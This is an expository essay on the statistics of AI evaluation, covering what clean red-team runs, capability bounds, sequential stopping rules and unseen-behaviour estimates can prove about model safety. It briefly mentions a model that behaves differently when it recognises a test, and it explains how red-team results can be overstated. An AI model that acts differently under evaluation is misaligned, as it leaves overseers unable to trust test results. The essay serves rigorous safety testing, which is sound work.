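It is difficult to know that the model has this structure, and *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that a small change in the assumed structure can remove the benefit. The paper defines a certificate as a set of examples that rules out every function in a given class except the intended one. It studies threshold circuits, whose gates add up weighted inputs and switch on when the total reaches a set level. Some functions have small certificates among circuits with a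 given number of gates. If the class also includes circuits with one more gate, each of the original functions needs a certificate that can be as large as the complete list of inputs.

The extra gate overrides the circuit's answer when the input matches a particular pattern. Each pattern gives a different faulty circuit that is wrong only on matching inputs, so a single test can rule out only one of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Their construction adds one attention head, a component that picks out relevant parts of the input, and six numbers to the internal representation at each position.

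They also find, as in the work on finite tests, that it matters whether the limit on mistakes is a number or a percentage. Allowing a modest number of mistakes hardly helps, because the certificate still grows exponentially with the length of the input. Fairly small certificates exist if a fixed percentage of mistakes is allowed, but the number of permitted mistakes then grows exponentially.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary models are not designed to fail on one secret pattern. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore also trained small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. For each length of 8, 10 and 12 bits, they collected 150 models that made no mistakes on two large sets of checks. On a held-out set, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models still made errors, though most of these made only a handful.

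The ten faulty 10-bit models all made errors on different examples. Ten well-chosen tests would have exposed all of them, but only someone who already knew where the errors were could have chosen those tests. Random sampling would have required 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the held-out set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten. Focusing on errors in the three highest digits helped, but at 12 bits one faulty model made no errors of that kind.

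So rare, scattered errors can arise from ordinary training, without anyone hiding them. The experiment doesn't show how common they are in large language models. Most of the small models made no errors on the held-out set, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training tends to produce functions that are easier to certify than the worst case.

### Knowing the whole task family

The negative and positive theorems both assume that evaluators know the task family completely. This makes the negative theorem stronger, since it shows that even complete knowledge doesn't help. But the assumption is hard to meet when applying the positive theorem, because evaluators need to know how likely each test item is in each environment to weight a result. They can easily work this out for a fixed question bank, but nobody can give the probability of every message that patients at a particular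 hospital will send next year.

A missing environment is worse than a poorly measured one because it has no estimate at all. If nobody thought of the 1,001st hospital, the 95% guarantee still holds for the other thousand but doesn't cover that one. This is the mathematical form of the gap that Balesni and colleagues worried about in the list of capabilities. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the evaluator knows the whole family of environments, and they leave to future work the case of evaluators who know only part of it or have to learn it.

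One way around the problem is to sample the tasks. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) test control programs, such as those that steer simulated robots, on tasks drawn at random from a distribution that need not be known. They run the program many times on each task to get a cautious lower estimate of its performance there. Their theorem combines the uncertainty within each task with the uncertainty from having seen only some tasks, which gives a guarantee such as "with 99% confidence, the program will reach the required level on at least 90% of new tasks".

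In the simplest example, an agent must take five steps without a mistake, and the chance of a mistake varies from task to task. The test uses 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each. Even if the agent clearly reached the required level on all 250, the formula would certify it on only about 96% of new tasks, at 99% confidence. More runs per task would not raise this figure much, because the number of tasks limits it.

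The guarantee applies to new tasks from the same distribution as the test tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the case where real use differs from that distribution to future work. Evaluators may be able to draw a fair sample for a robot used in a range of similar warehouses. For misuse of a general-purpose model, it's hard to see what they would sample from, since the misusers of most concern will not volunteer their tasks.

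### A gap between what a system has shown and what remains possible

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, August 2026) proposes reporting two boundaries instead of a single estimate. The inner boundary contains everything evaluators have seen the system do. The outer boundary contains everything their tests have not ruled out. The system's true abilities lie in between, and evaluators can stop when the gap, which Liu calls a stopping certificate, is small enough.

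The simplest case has one task, which the system can pass or fail. Suppose the best prompt so far succeeds 60% of the time, and evaluators have reason to believe that no way of using the system within the budget would beat it by more than 5 percentage points. Ignoring sampling error, the best achievable success rate is then between 60% and 65%.

With more tasks, a strategy becomes a table of the probability of each action in each situation, and a capability becomes a set of such tables. Evaluators build the inner boundary from the strategies they have elicited and all mixtures of them. They build the outer boundary from probes, which are scoring rules that reward different combinations of actions. The best score the system can reach on a probe rules out every table that would score higher. If the two boundaries are close, they also limit how well the system could do on other objectives over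 the same situations and actions, including untested ones.

This requires evaluators to declare a finite list of situations and actions in advance and to fix the budget, such as the number of tokens or tool calls. Every situation must also have a positive probability of coming up. The number of probes needed can grow exponentially. For ten situations with two actions each and a gap of 0.1 (on the scale that Liu uses), the number that the theorem guarantees to be enough is above 10^22. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but Liu proves that exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

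Liu also proves a different kind of negative result for open-ended use. It applies when evaluators want to reconstruct how a system responds to every yes-or-no task, and its answers on one task reveal nothing about the others. If their probes cover the tasks that make up 90% of use, the worst-case error is 0.05, half of the remaining 10%. If use is so varied that no single task has a positive probability, the worst-case error is 0.5 after any finite number of probes, no better than assuming the system answers every task by coin flip.

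The most troublesome assumption is that evaluators come close to the best possible score on each probe. If their elicitation falls short, they set the outer boundary too low. For example, evaluators who took GPT-4 Turbo's first score on CyberSecEval 2 as nearly optimal would have set the boundary far below the score the same model achieved in a better scaffold.

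## What a red-team run with no failures proves

Red teaming tests a model by trying to provoke it into harmful behaviour. A failure is a harmful output, such as usable instructions for something dangerous. In the terms of earlier sections, this would be a success, because it proves that the model can produce that output. Evaluators may run hundreds of prompts without a failure, and companies cite these clean runs as evidence that a model is safe to release. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people often treat red-teaming results as a guarantee when they are only an indicator.

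Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a red-team run with no failures provides. If a few hundred prompts produce no failures, that is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000.

### Where the rule of three comes from

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, and the results are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* prompts without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 299 prompts is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

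Evaluators who have already seen a clean run can turn the calculation around and ask how high the failure rate could be. The highest rate that still gives a clean run at least 5% of the time solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed in a 1983 medical paper titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

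AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher than 0.57%, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

Kaur's figures for the chance of a clean run show how quickly the evidence weakens as failures become rarer:

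| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

### How far a clean run should change someone's mind

A clean run is evidence of safety only if it is more likely with a safe model than with an unsafe one. Suppose an unsafe model would fail at rate *p*₁ and an acceptable one at the lower rate *p*₀. The chances of a clean run are (1 − *p*₁)^*n* and (1 − *p*₀)^*n*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

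Λ = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*.

To update their beliefs, evaluators multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ. With 520 clean prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, which lowers a 50% chance that the model is unsafe to about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the chance falls only to about 44%.

How small Λ needs to be depends on the stakes. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, Λ must be at most 0.01. When the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one, reaching 0.01 takes 915 clean prompts for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an example of the most that anyone could run. With that many prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

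All of Kaur's examples of this kind compare a failure rate with half that rate. This is the right comparison if a company claims that a new version fails half as often, which Kaur says is the most common claim of improvement in safety reports. For the claim that a model lacks an ability, zero is a more natural comparison, and it makes clean runs stronger evidence. For small rates, Λ is roughly e^(−*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)), so changing *p*₀ from half of *p*₁ to zero doubles the exponent. Reducing the odds of a 1% failure rate by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts when the alternative is 0.5%, but only 230 when it is zero. Halving the number of prompts needed makes little difference when a test is a thousand times too small, so Kaur's conclusions about very rare failures still hold.

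The choice matters much more for another of Kaur's results. For 520 prompts and an unsafe rate above about 0.13%, Kaur finds that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. But if the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, evaluators should expect about five failures at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so even a run with one failure favours the lower rate. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure favours the lower rate once the unsafe rate exceeds about 0.27%. If the alternative is a model that never fails, one genuine failure rules it out, no matter how many other prompts produce no failure.

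Kaur also writes that a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is" when the question is whether a model can produce an output at all. This is true only while *np* is small, where *n* is the number of prompts and *p* is the rate at which a capable model produces the output. If an incapable model never produces it, the ratio is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). For *p* = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.95 after 50 prompts, 0.59 after 520 and 0.05 after 2,995.

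A run with no failures is no evidence against an ability that the test prompts cannot bring out, since *p*, the chance that a capable model shows the ability on a given prompt, is then zero. Evaluators usually don't know whether this is the case. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable model would never show the ability on prompts of this kind, and a 70% chance that it would show it on 1% of them. After *n* prompts with no failures, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99^*n*, which never falls below 0.3. A 50% belief that the model is capable therefore cannot fall below about 23% unless the evaluators try a different kind of prompt.

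### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used test suites. The calculation uses only each suite's item count and assumed failure rates, so it assesses the suites' size, not their quality. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to keep the chance of missing a 1% failure rate below 5%. None has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% failure rate; the largest has 2,100.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability requires 3,679 prompts per model. A comparison using AdvBench would detect that drop only 22.6% of the time.

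Two of the suites don't fit the audit well. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about releasing a model, but answering every multiple-choice question correctly would be weak evidence of what a model writes when asked for something dangerous.

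Published results often leave out the numbers readers need for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one measurement that came with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

### Why a test needs a positive control

The failure rate in these formulas depends on both the model and the testing set-up, including the rule for deciding what counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harmfulness on the same model outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the measured success rate of attacks, and in one comparison it changed which model seemed more robust. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of such rates are between rates that measure different things.

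Kaur therefore rewrites the likelihood ratio in terms of the whole testing procedure. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the procedure reports a harmful result from a model that has the dangerous ability, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from a model that lacks it. (A false report can occur if a judge mistakes vague text for real instructions.) The likelihood ratio for a null result is then (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

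If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, one run with no failures favours the model being incapable by 9 to 1. With a fixed set of prompts that has a failure rate of 0.1% for a capable model and 0.05% for an incapable one, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get evidence that strong. If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 85%, one run with no failures favours the model being incapable by only 1.5 to 1, and if both are 90%, it gives no evidence either way. Reporting only that a red team breaks 90% of models omits *q*₀, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

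To measure *q*₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. They run the same procedure on it and count how often they detect the capability. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build models that could serve this purpose but almost never report the resulting detection rate. Measuring *q*₀ is harder because evaluators need a model they can be confident is acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on *q*₀, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence a null result provides.

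The rule of three applies to the control as well. If a procedure finds the ability in all ten attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the procedure misses it less than 26% of the time. The control must also resemble the model under test. If the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the control's detection rate will be higher than the rate for the new model.

In automatic program repair, language models often reproduce the human developer's fix exactly. *Decided or Open?* (2026) uses these copies as a control to check the testing software, which takes almost no extra work. Under a few conditions, such as fair tests, a copy of the correct fix must pass, so the share of copies recorded as failing shows how often the software rejects correct answers.

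Evaluators can mistake a broken test for a null result if they don't check the full logs. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a practice computer system. An overloaded online service cut short 39 of one model's runs. An earlier draft of the paper counted the error messages as safety refusals, and only a check of the full logs revealed the mistake.

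### When a hundred prompts are one trial

The formulas use the number of independent trials. If a skilled red-teamer tries a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the previous answer, the prompts are not independent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and says that counting each prompt separately is the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the formulas in their own favour.

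At 95% confidence, a hundred independent clean prompts would bound the failure rate at about 3%, but one clean campaign shows only that such campaigns succeed less than 95% of the time. Five clean campaigns lower this bound to 45%. A positive control can make a single campaign much more informative. If such campaigns are known to find the ability 90% of the time when it exists, and never report it when it doesn't, one clean campaign divides the odds that the model has the ability by ten.

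Erdem cites a survey that found that earlier studies of AI attackers typically ran each model only 1 to 10 times. The least successful of Erdem's four models achieved its full goal in 25 of 100 runs. If a model with that success rate were run five times, there would be a 24% chance that it never achieved its full goal.

Campaigns count as separate trials only if each starts from scratch, with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Even then, campaigns with the same instructions may all overlook the same failures. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the instructions for automated red teaming changed both the attacks and the harms they uncovered. Campaigns that use the same attacking model may also overlook the same failures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two copies of one model worked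 on a task in sequence, and when at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time.

Fixed sets of prompts have a milder version of this problem because they often contain many variations on a few templates. If a model handles one variation safely, it will probably handle the next one safely too. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results within a group are independent and 1 if they are always the same. For groups of *m* prompts, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

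Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate for clean runs and recommends a beta-binomial distribution, in which each group has its own failure rate. If 520 prompts come in 20 groups of 26 and ρ is 0.1, the beta-binomial gives a model with an overall failure rate of 1% an 8% chance of a clean run, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.2%. If ρ were 1, the 520 prompts would amount to 20 trials, and the bound would be 14%.

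Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group. Kaur's example is the 2023 report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That suggests a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so nobody can work out the rate per response, which is the rate relevant to users.

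### From test prompts to real use

A clean run bounds the failure rate only on prompts like those in the test. Users may send very different prompts, just as the self-driving car may meet snow, which its tests almost never included. Kaur compared the text of AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the messages. This is limited evidence that the suites differ from real attacks, because most people aren't trying to misuse a chatbot, and attack prompts should look unlike ordinary conversation. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the suites with.

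A clean run puts no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that connects test prompts to real ones. If evaluators know that no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use can be at most ten times the rate in the test. The 520 clean prompts then give a bound of 5.7%. It's hard to see how anyone could establish a maximum ratio like this for people who are actively looking for weaknesses.

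Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that the benchmarks used to claim that automated red teams outperform human ones measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that developers drew up in advance. They therefore miss any harm the developers left out. Gaikwad found that prompts in languages other than English produced harms in a current model that English benchmarks had missed.

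### Watching the results and deciding when to stop

So far, the number of prompts has been fixed in advance. In practice, people often look at results as they come in and decide whether to continue. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect of this in medicine. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and doctors stop the trial as soon as a test finds a difference at the 5% level. With one look at the data, they wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The rate rises to 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. If they keep looking indefinitely, they are certain to find a difference eventually.

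Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each, such as 1.58% for five looks or 1.06% for ten. In one cancer trial, tumours had shrunk by the fifth look in 53% of patients on one drug combination and 34% on the other. This difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it was not significant at the threshold for five looks.

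*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to AI benchmarks. In results from 206 models that process images and text, evaluators could have saved 80% of the cost by stopping once a score was accurate to within 2.5 points. The method assumes that test statistics roughly follow a bell curve, so it works poorly for rare failures. When no failures have appeared, the usual variance estimate is zero, which makes the result look perfectly precise.

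Red teaming has its own form of repeated looks, because developers who see a failure try to fix the model and test it again. Suppose the model fails on 1% of prompts, none of the fixes works, and the developers start again after each failure until 299 fresh prompts in a row produce no failures. Each attempt has a 4.95% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0495)^20, or about 64%.

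The error arises because each restart discards the earlier failures. If the developers pass on the eleventh attempt, their full record will typically contain ten failures in about 1,140 prompts, a rate of almost 0.9%. Discarding the old results would be right if the fixes had worked, but the developers can't assume that they did.

Real fixes are often incomplete. *P2Patch* (2026) tested automatic repairs of security flaws, each of which had already blocked the attack that prompted it. In 41 of 101 runs, further testing found another way to exploit the same flaw. Retesting therefore also requires new prompts, since a repair that passes the old ones may work only on those.

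### Tests that allow for early stopping

Developers can correct for restarts by dividing the permitted error among the attempts. If they plan for at most 20 attempts, they can allow each a 0.25% chance of a false pass, which requires 597 clean prompts instead of 299. If they don't want to set a maximum, they can allow 2.5% for the first attempt and halve the allowance for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then requires 368 clean prompts, each later one requires about 69 more than the one before, and the twentieth requires 1,678.

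*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to programs that repeatedly edit themselves. In each round, its method decides whether any edited version is good enough to replace the current one, or returns "undecided" if the budget runs out. If the error levels of all the rounds add up to at most 5%, the chance of at least one wrong verdict across all rounds is at most 5%. In six recorded series of edits, one form of the method reached a correct verdict in every round after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores.

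For a single unchanged model, evaluators can use a test that lets them check the results after every prompt. They keep a score that starts at 1. Each clean prompt multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. Each factor is the probability of that result at a failure rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. The model passes if the score ever reaches 20.

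If the true failure rate is 1%, the score behaves like money in a fair bet. Its expected value after the next prompt equals its current value, because 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1. At higher failure rates, the bet is unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the evaluators check the score.

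A clean run has to be only slightly longer, 332 prompts instead of 299, and a failure adds about 254 clean prompts to the test instead of forcing a restart. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% passes after about 445 prompts on average. The same model would be rejected 26% of the time if a single failure in 299 prompts ruled it out.

Abraham Wald published the classic version of this test, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It also has a lower limit at which the model fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a more general form to certify teams of AI agents, since people monitor deployed systems continuously instead of stopping at a planned number of tests. The error rate they measured never exceeded 4.71%.

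A confidence sequence applies the same idea to every possible failure rate. Evaluators keep a score for each rate and discard the rate if its score reaches 20. With at least 95% probability, they never discard the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds such sequences for benchmark scores and uses older models' results to choose the most informative questions. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better.

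When failures are rare, the number of clean results needed depends heavily on the formula. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that doesn't account for how little results vary when almost all of them are clean. With that formula, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 1% would take about 32,300 clean results, almost 100 times as many as with the running score.

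Other tools stop testing once an estimate has become precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one called optstop, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers. Optstop calculates a range of plausible success rates and stops when the range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trial settings, it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and hardly changed the scores.

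A narrow range can be misleading when a model succeeds only rarely. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. If the 97% range had to be narrower than 5 percentage points, a simplified version of the rule, with one success rate and no prior preference among rates, would stop after 68 attempts without a success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 68 attempts about half the time. The tool therefore treats the range as five times as wide when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In the simplified version, this raises the number of attempts to 348 and reduces the chance that such a model fails them all to 3%.

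Pilditch's method is Bayesian, so its conclusions follow from the data and prior assumptions regardless of why testing stopped. But the method doesn't guarantee how often it will be wrong. In one simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

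## Estimating how many kinds of behaviour remain unseen

A red-team run that finds nothing is evidence only about the kind of harmful output testers were looking for. Evaluators who explore a model more broadly see many kinds of behaviour, some hundreds of times and others only once, and want to know how many kinds they have missed. The standard way to estimate this relies on the kinds seen only once or twice. According to his colleague I. J. Good, Alan Turing devised the first such estimate while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

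### The kinds seen exactly once

Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 probes, all drawn at random from the same source, and sort the responses into kinds. Twenty kinds appear exactly once, ten appear exactly twice, and the rest appear more often. The discovery probability is the chance that the next probe shows a kind of behaviour not seen before. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

*f*₁/*n* = 20/1,000 = 2%,

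where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* is the number of probes.

To see why this works, suppose that one of the 1,000 results, picked at random, had come last. It would have been new only if no other result in the record was of the same kind, which is true of 20 of the 1,000.

The estimate's standard error is approximately √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here that is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true chance is probably between 0.8% and 3.2%. If every kind had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but there could still be unseen kinds. By the rule of three, a kind that makes up 0.3% of responses has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 probes.

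### Twenty unseen kinds or 1,600

A discovery probability of 2% could come from a few unseen kinds or from thousands of much rarer ones. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on their number:

*f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 20²/(2 × 10) = 20.

The formula follows from the chances of seeing a rare kind zero, one or two times. If a kind appears λ times on average in a search of this length, these chances are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. If all the rare kinds have the same λ, the expected number of unseen kinds equals *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), using the expected values of *f*₁ and *f*₂. If λ varies, the expected number can only be higher, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

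It can be much higher, as two imaginary models show. Both also have common behaviours, which the evaluators have seen many times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer kinds | 54, each in 1 of 1,000 responses | 120, each in 1 of 200 responses, and 1,600, each in 1 of 100,000 |
| Seen once in 1,000 probes | 20 | 20 |
| Seen twice | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the next probe shows a new kind | 2% | 2% |
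| Unseen kinds | 20 | 1,585 |
| New kinds in the next 1,000 probes | 13 | 17 |
| New kinds in the next 100,000 probes | 20 | 1,002 |

The numbers are rounded averages. Evaluators who looked only at the kinds of behaviour seen once or twice could not tell the models apart. They could forecast the next 1,000 probes fairly well for either model, but not the next 100,000. Ecologists use the same formulas to estimate how many species they have missed, and their rule of thumb is to forecast no further than twice the original sample size.

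### A stopping rule for software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, a kind of automated software testing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs, and testers check whether any cause a crash or another error. In Böhme's analogy, each input is an animal, and its path through the program's code is its species.

If a fuzzer finds no vulnerability in a week, the program may still have one that the fuzzer could find. Böhme measures this residual risk by the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input shows a kind of behaviour not seen before. An input that exposes an undiscovered vulnerability shows a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input exposes one cannot be higher than the discovery probability.

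Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 447 paths exactly once and 70 exactly twice. The discovery probability was about 7 in a million, and by Chao's formula AFL had found 78% of the paths within its reach. After 24 hours, the discovery probability had fallen to 0.8 in a million and the estimated share of paths found had risen to 98%. By the end of the week, AFL had found no crashes and 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths.

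Without these estimates, testers might have looked at how long ago AFL last found a new path, which would have misled them both times. After 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier, although the estimate implied one every minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had last found one 31 seconds earlier, although the estimate implied one every 15 minutes.

The residual risk is a loose bound on vulnerabilities alone. After 63.6 million inputs without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound about 150 times lower than Böhme's figure, if AFL always draws inputs in the same way and the error checks catch every vulnerability. The discovery probability instead indicates how much of the program's behaviour testers have not yet tested.

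Under Böhme's suggested stopping rule, a search counts as incomplete while the estimated share of paths found is below 95% and as nearly complete from 98%, and between those figures testers decide on other grounds. A client could also set a maximum residual risk, such as 1 in 100 million. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) shows why some such rule is needed. It describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

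To test the estimates, Böhme fuzzed each of six programs ten times, for 100 hours per run. For a parser called json, the estimated share of paths found was 98.7% after six hours, and the next 42 hours added only 45 paths. For libxml2, another parser, the estimated share was only 66% after 100 hours, when the runs had found about 7,700 paths on average. When Böhme extended the runs to 800 hours, they found about 3,200 more. A simpler stopping rule built into AFL would have ended the search of a third program, openssl, after six hours, but the runs later found about 400 more paths.

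Böhme also reports that the estimated total number of paths came within 10% of the true value within 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for the other two. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the "true" value was the estimate at the end of the same 100-hour run, so the error had to shrink to zero by then.

### When the search learns from its results

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of drawing each kind stays the same throughout the search. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps the inputs that reached new code and makes new inputs by altering them. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

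The forecast error was largest early on. Ten minutes into one run on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Coverage can jump suddenly like this when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", a code that must appear at the start of a file or the program rejects it.

Some jumps came much later. One run on libjpeg-turbo seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after about 65 hours. Böhme warns that during such a plateau, a tester could wrongly conclude that the search had passed the threshold for stopping.

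Böhme found that the bias fades as discoveries become rarer, since AFL then has fewer new inputs to build on. This is reassuring on average, but a tester in the middle of a run can't tell a plateau before a jump from a plateau at the end.

People who test language models also follow up on what they find. Suppose the evaluators in the first example send one variation of each prompt that produced a one-off behaviour, and each variation produces that behaviour again. All 20 kinds have now appeared twice, so the estimated discovery probability falls from 2% to zero, although the evaluators have learned nothing about what else the model might do. They can avoid this by counting only the random probes.

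### How many theorems a language model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related method to estimate how much knowledge language models have that has not yet appeared in their answers. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times to list 50 human diseases. They checked the answers against reference works, merged different names for the same item, and counted how often each item appeared.

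Their estimator predicts how many new items would appear in *t* times as many further answers. The original version, without smoothing, is

*t f*₁ − *t*² *f*₂ + *t*³ *f*₃ − …

For Model A and *t* = 1, this gives 20 − 10 + 3.3 − 0.8 + …, or about 13, as in the table. But Li and colleagues used *t* = 100, where one more item that appeared twice would lower the estimate by 10,000.

The smoothed version keeps only the first *k* terms and shrinks each one. It multiplies the term for items seen *s* times by the probability of at least *s* successes in *k* trials, each with success probability 1/(*t* + 1). With *k* = 8 and *t* = 100, each item seen once adds about 7.7 to the estimate, and each item seen twice subtracts about 26.

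The seen knowledge ratio is the number of items seen divided by the estimated total. Li and colleagues' results for six of the models show how widely it varied:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
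| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

Including estimates of unseen items changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than the newer GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total of seen and unseen theorems. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because GPT-4o was trained on more data.

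Other results are hard to believe as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can almost certainly state more than 201 theorems, and more than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B can. It more likely kept giving the same famous answers to this prompt. The estimates also rose when Li and colleagues made the prompt clearer, asked for more theorems at a time or made the model's word choice more random. The estimates therefore describe a model's output under a particular prompt and setting.

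Some of the estimated totals contradict each other. Li and colleagues also made a broader count of mathematical concepts, which included theorems, lemmas, laws and formulas. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the estimates were 515 theorems but only 478 concepts of all kinds. For DeepSeek-V3, they were 241 theorems and 203 concepts. For Mistral 7B, they were 1,723 diseases that affect a particular part of the body but only 1,276 diseases overall.

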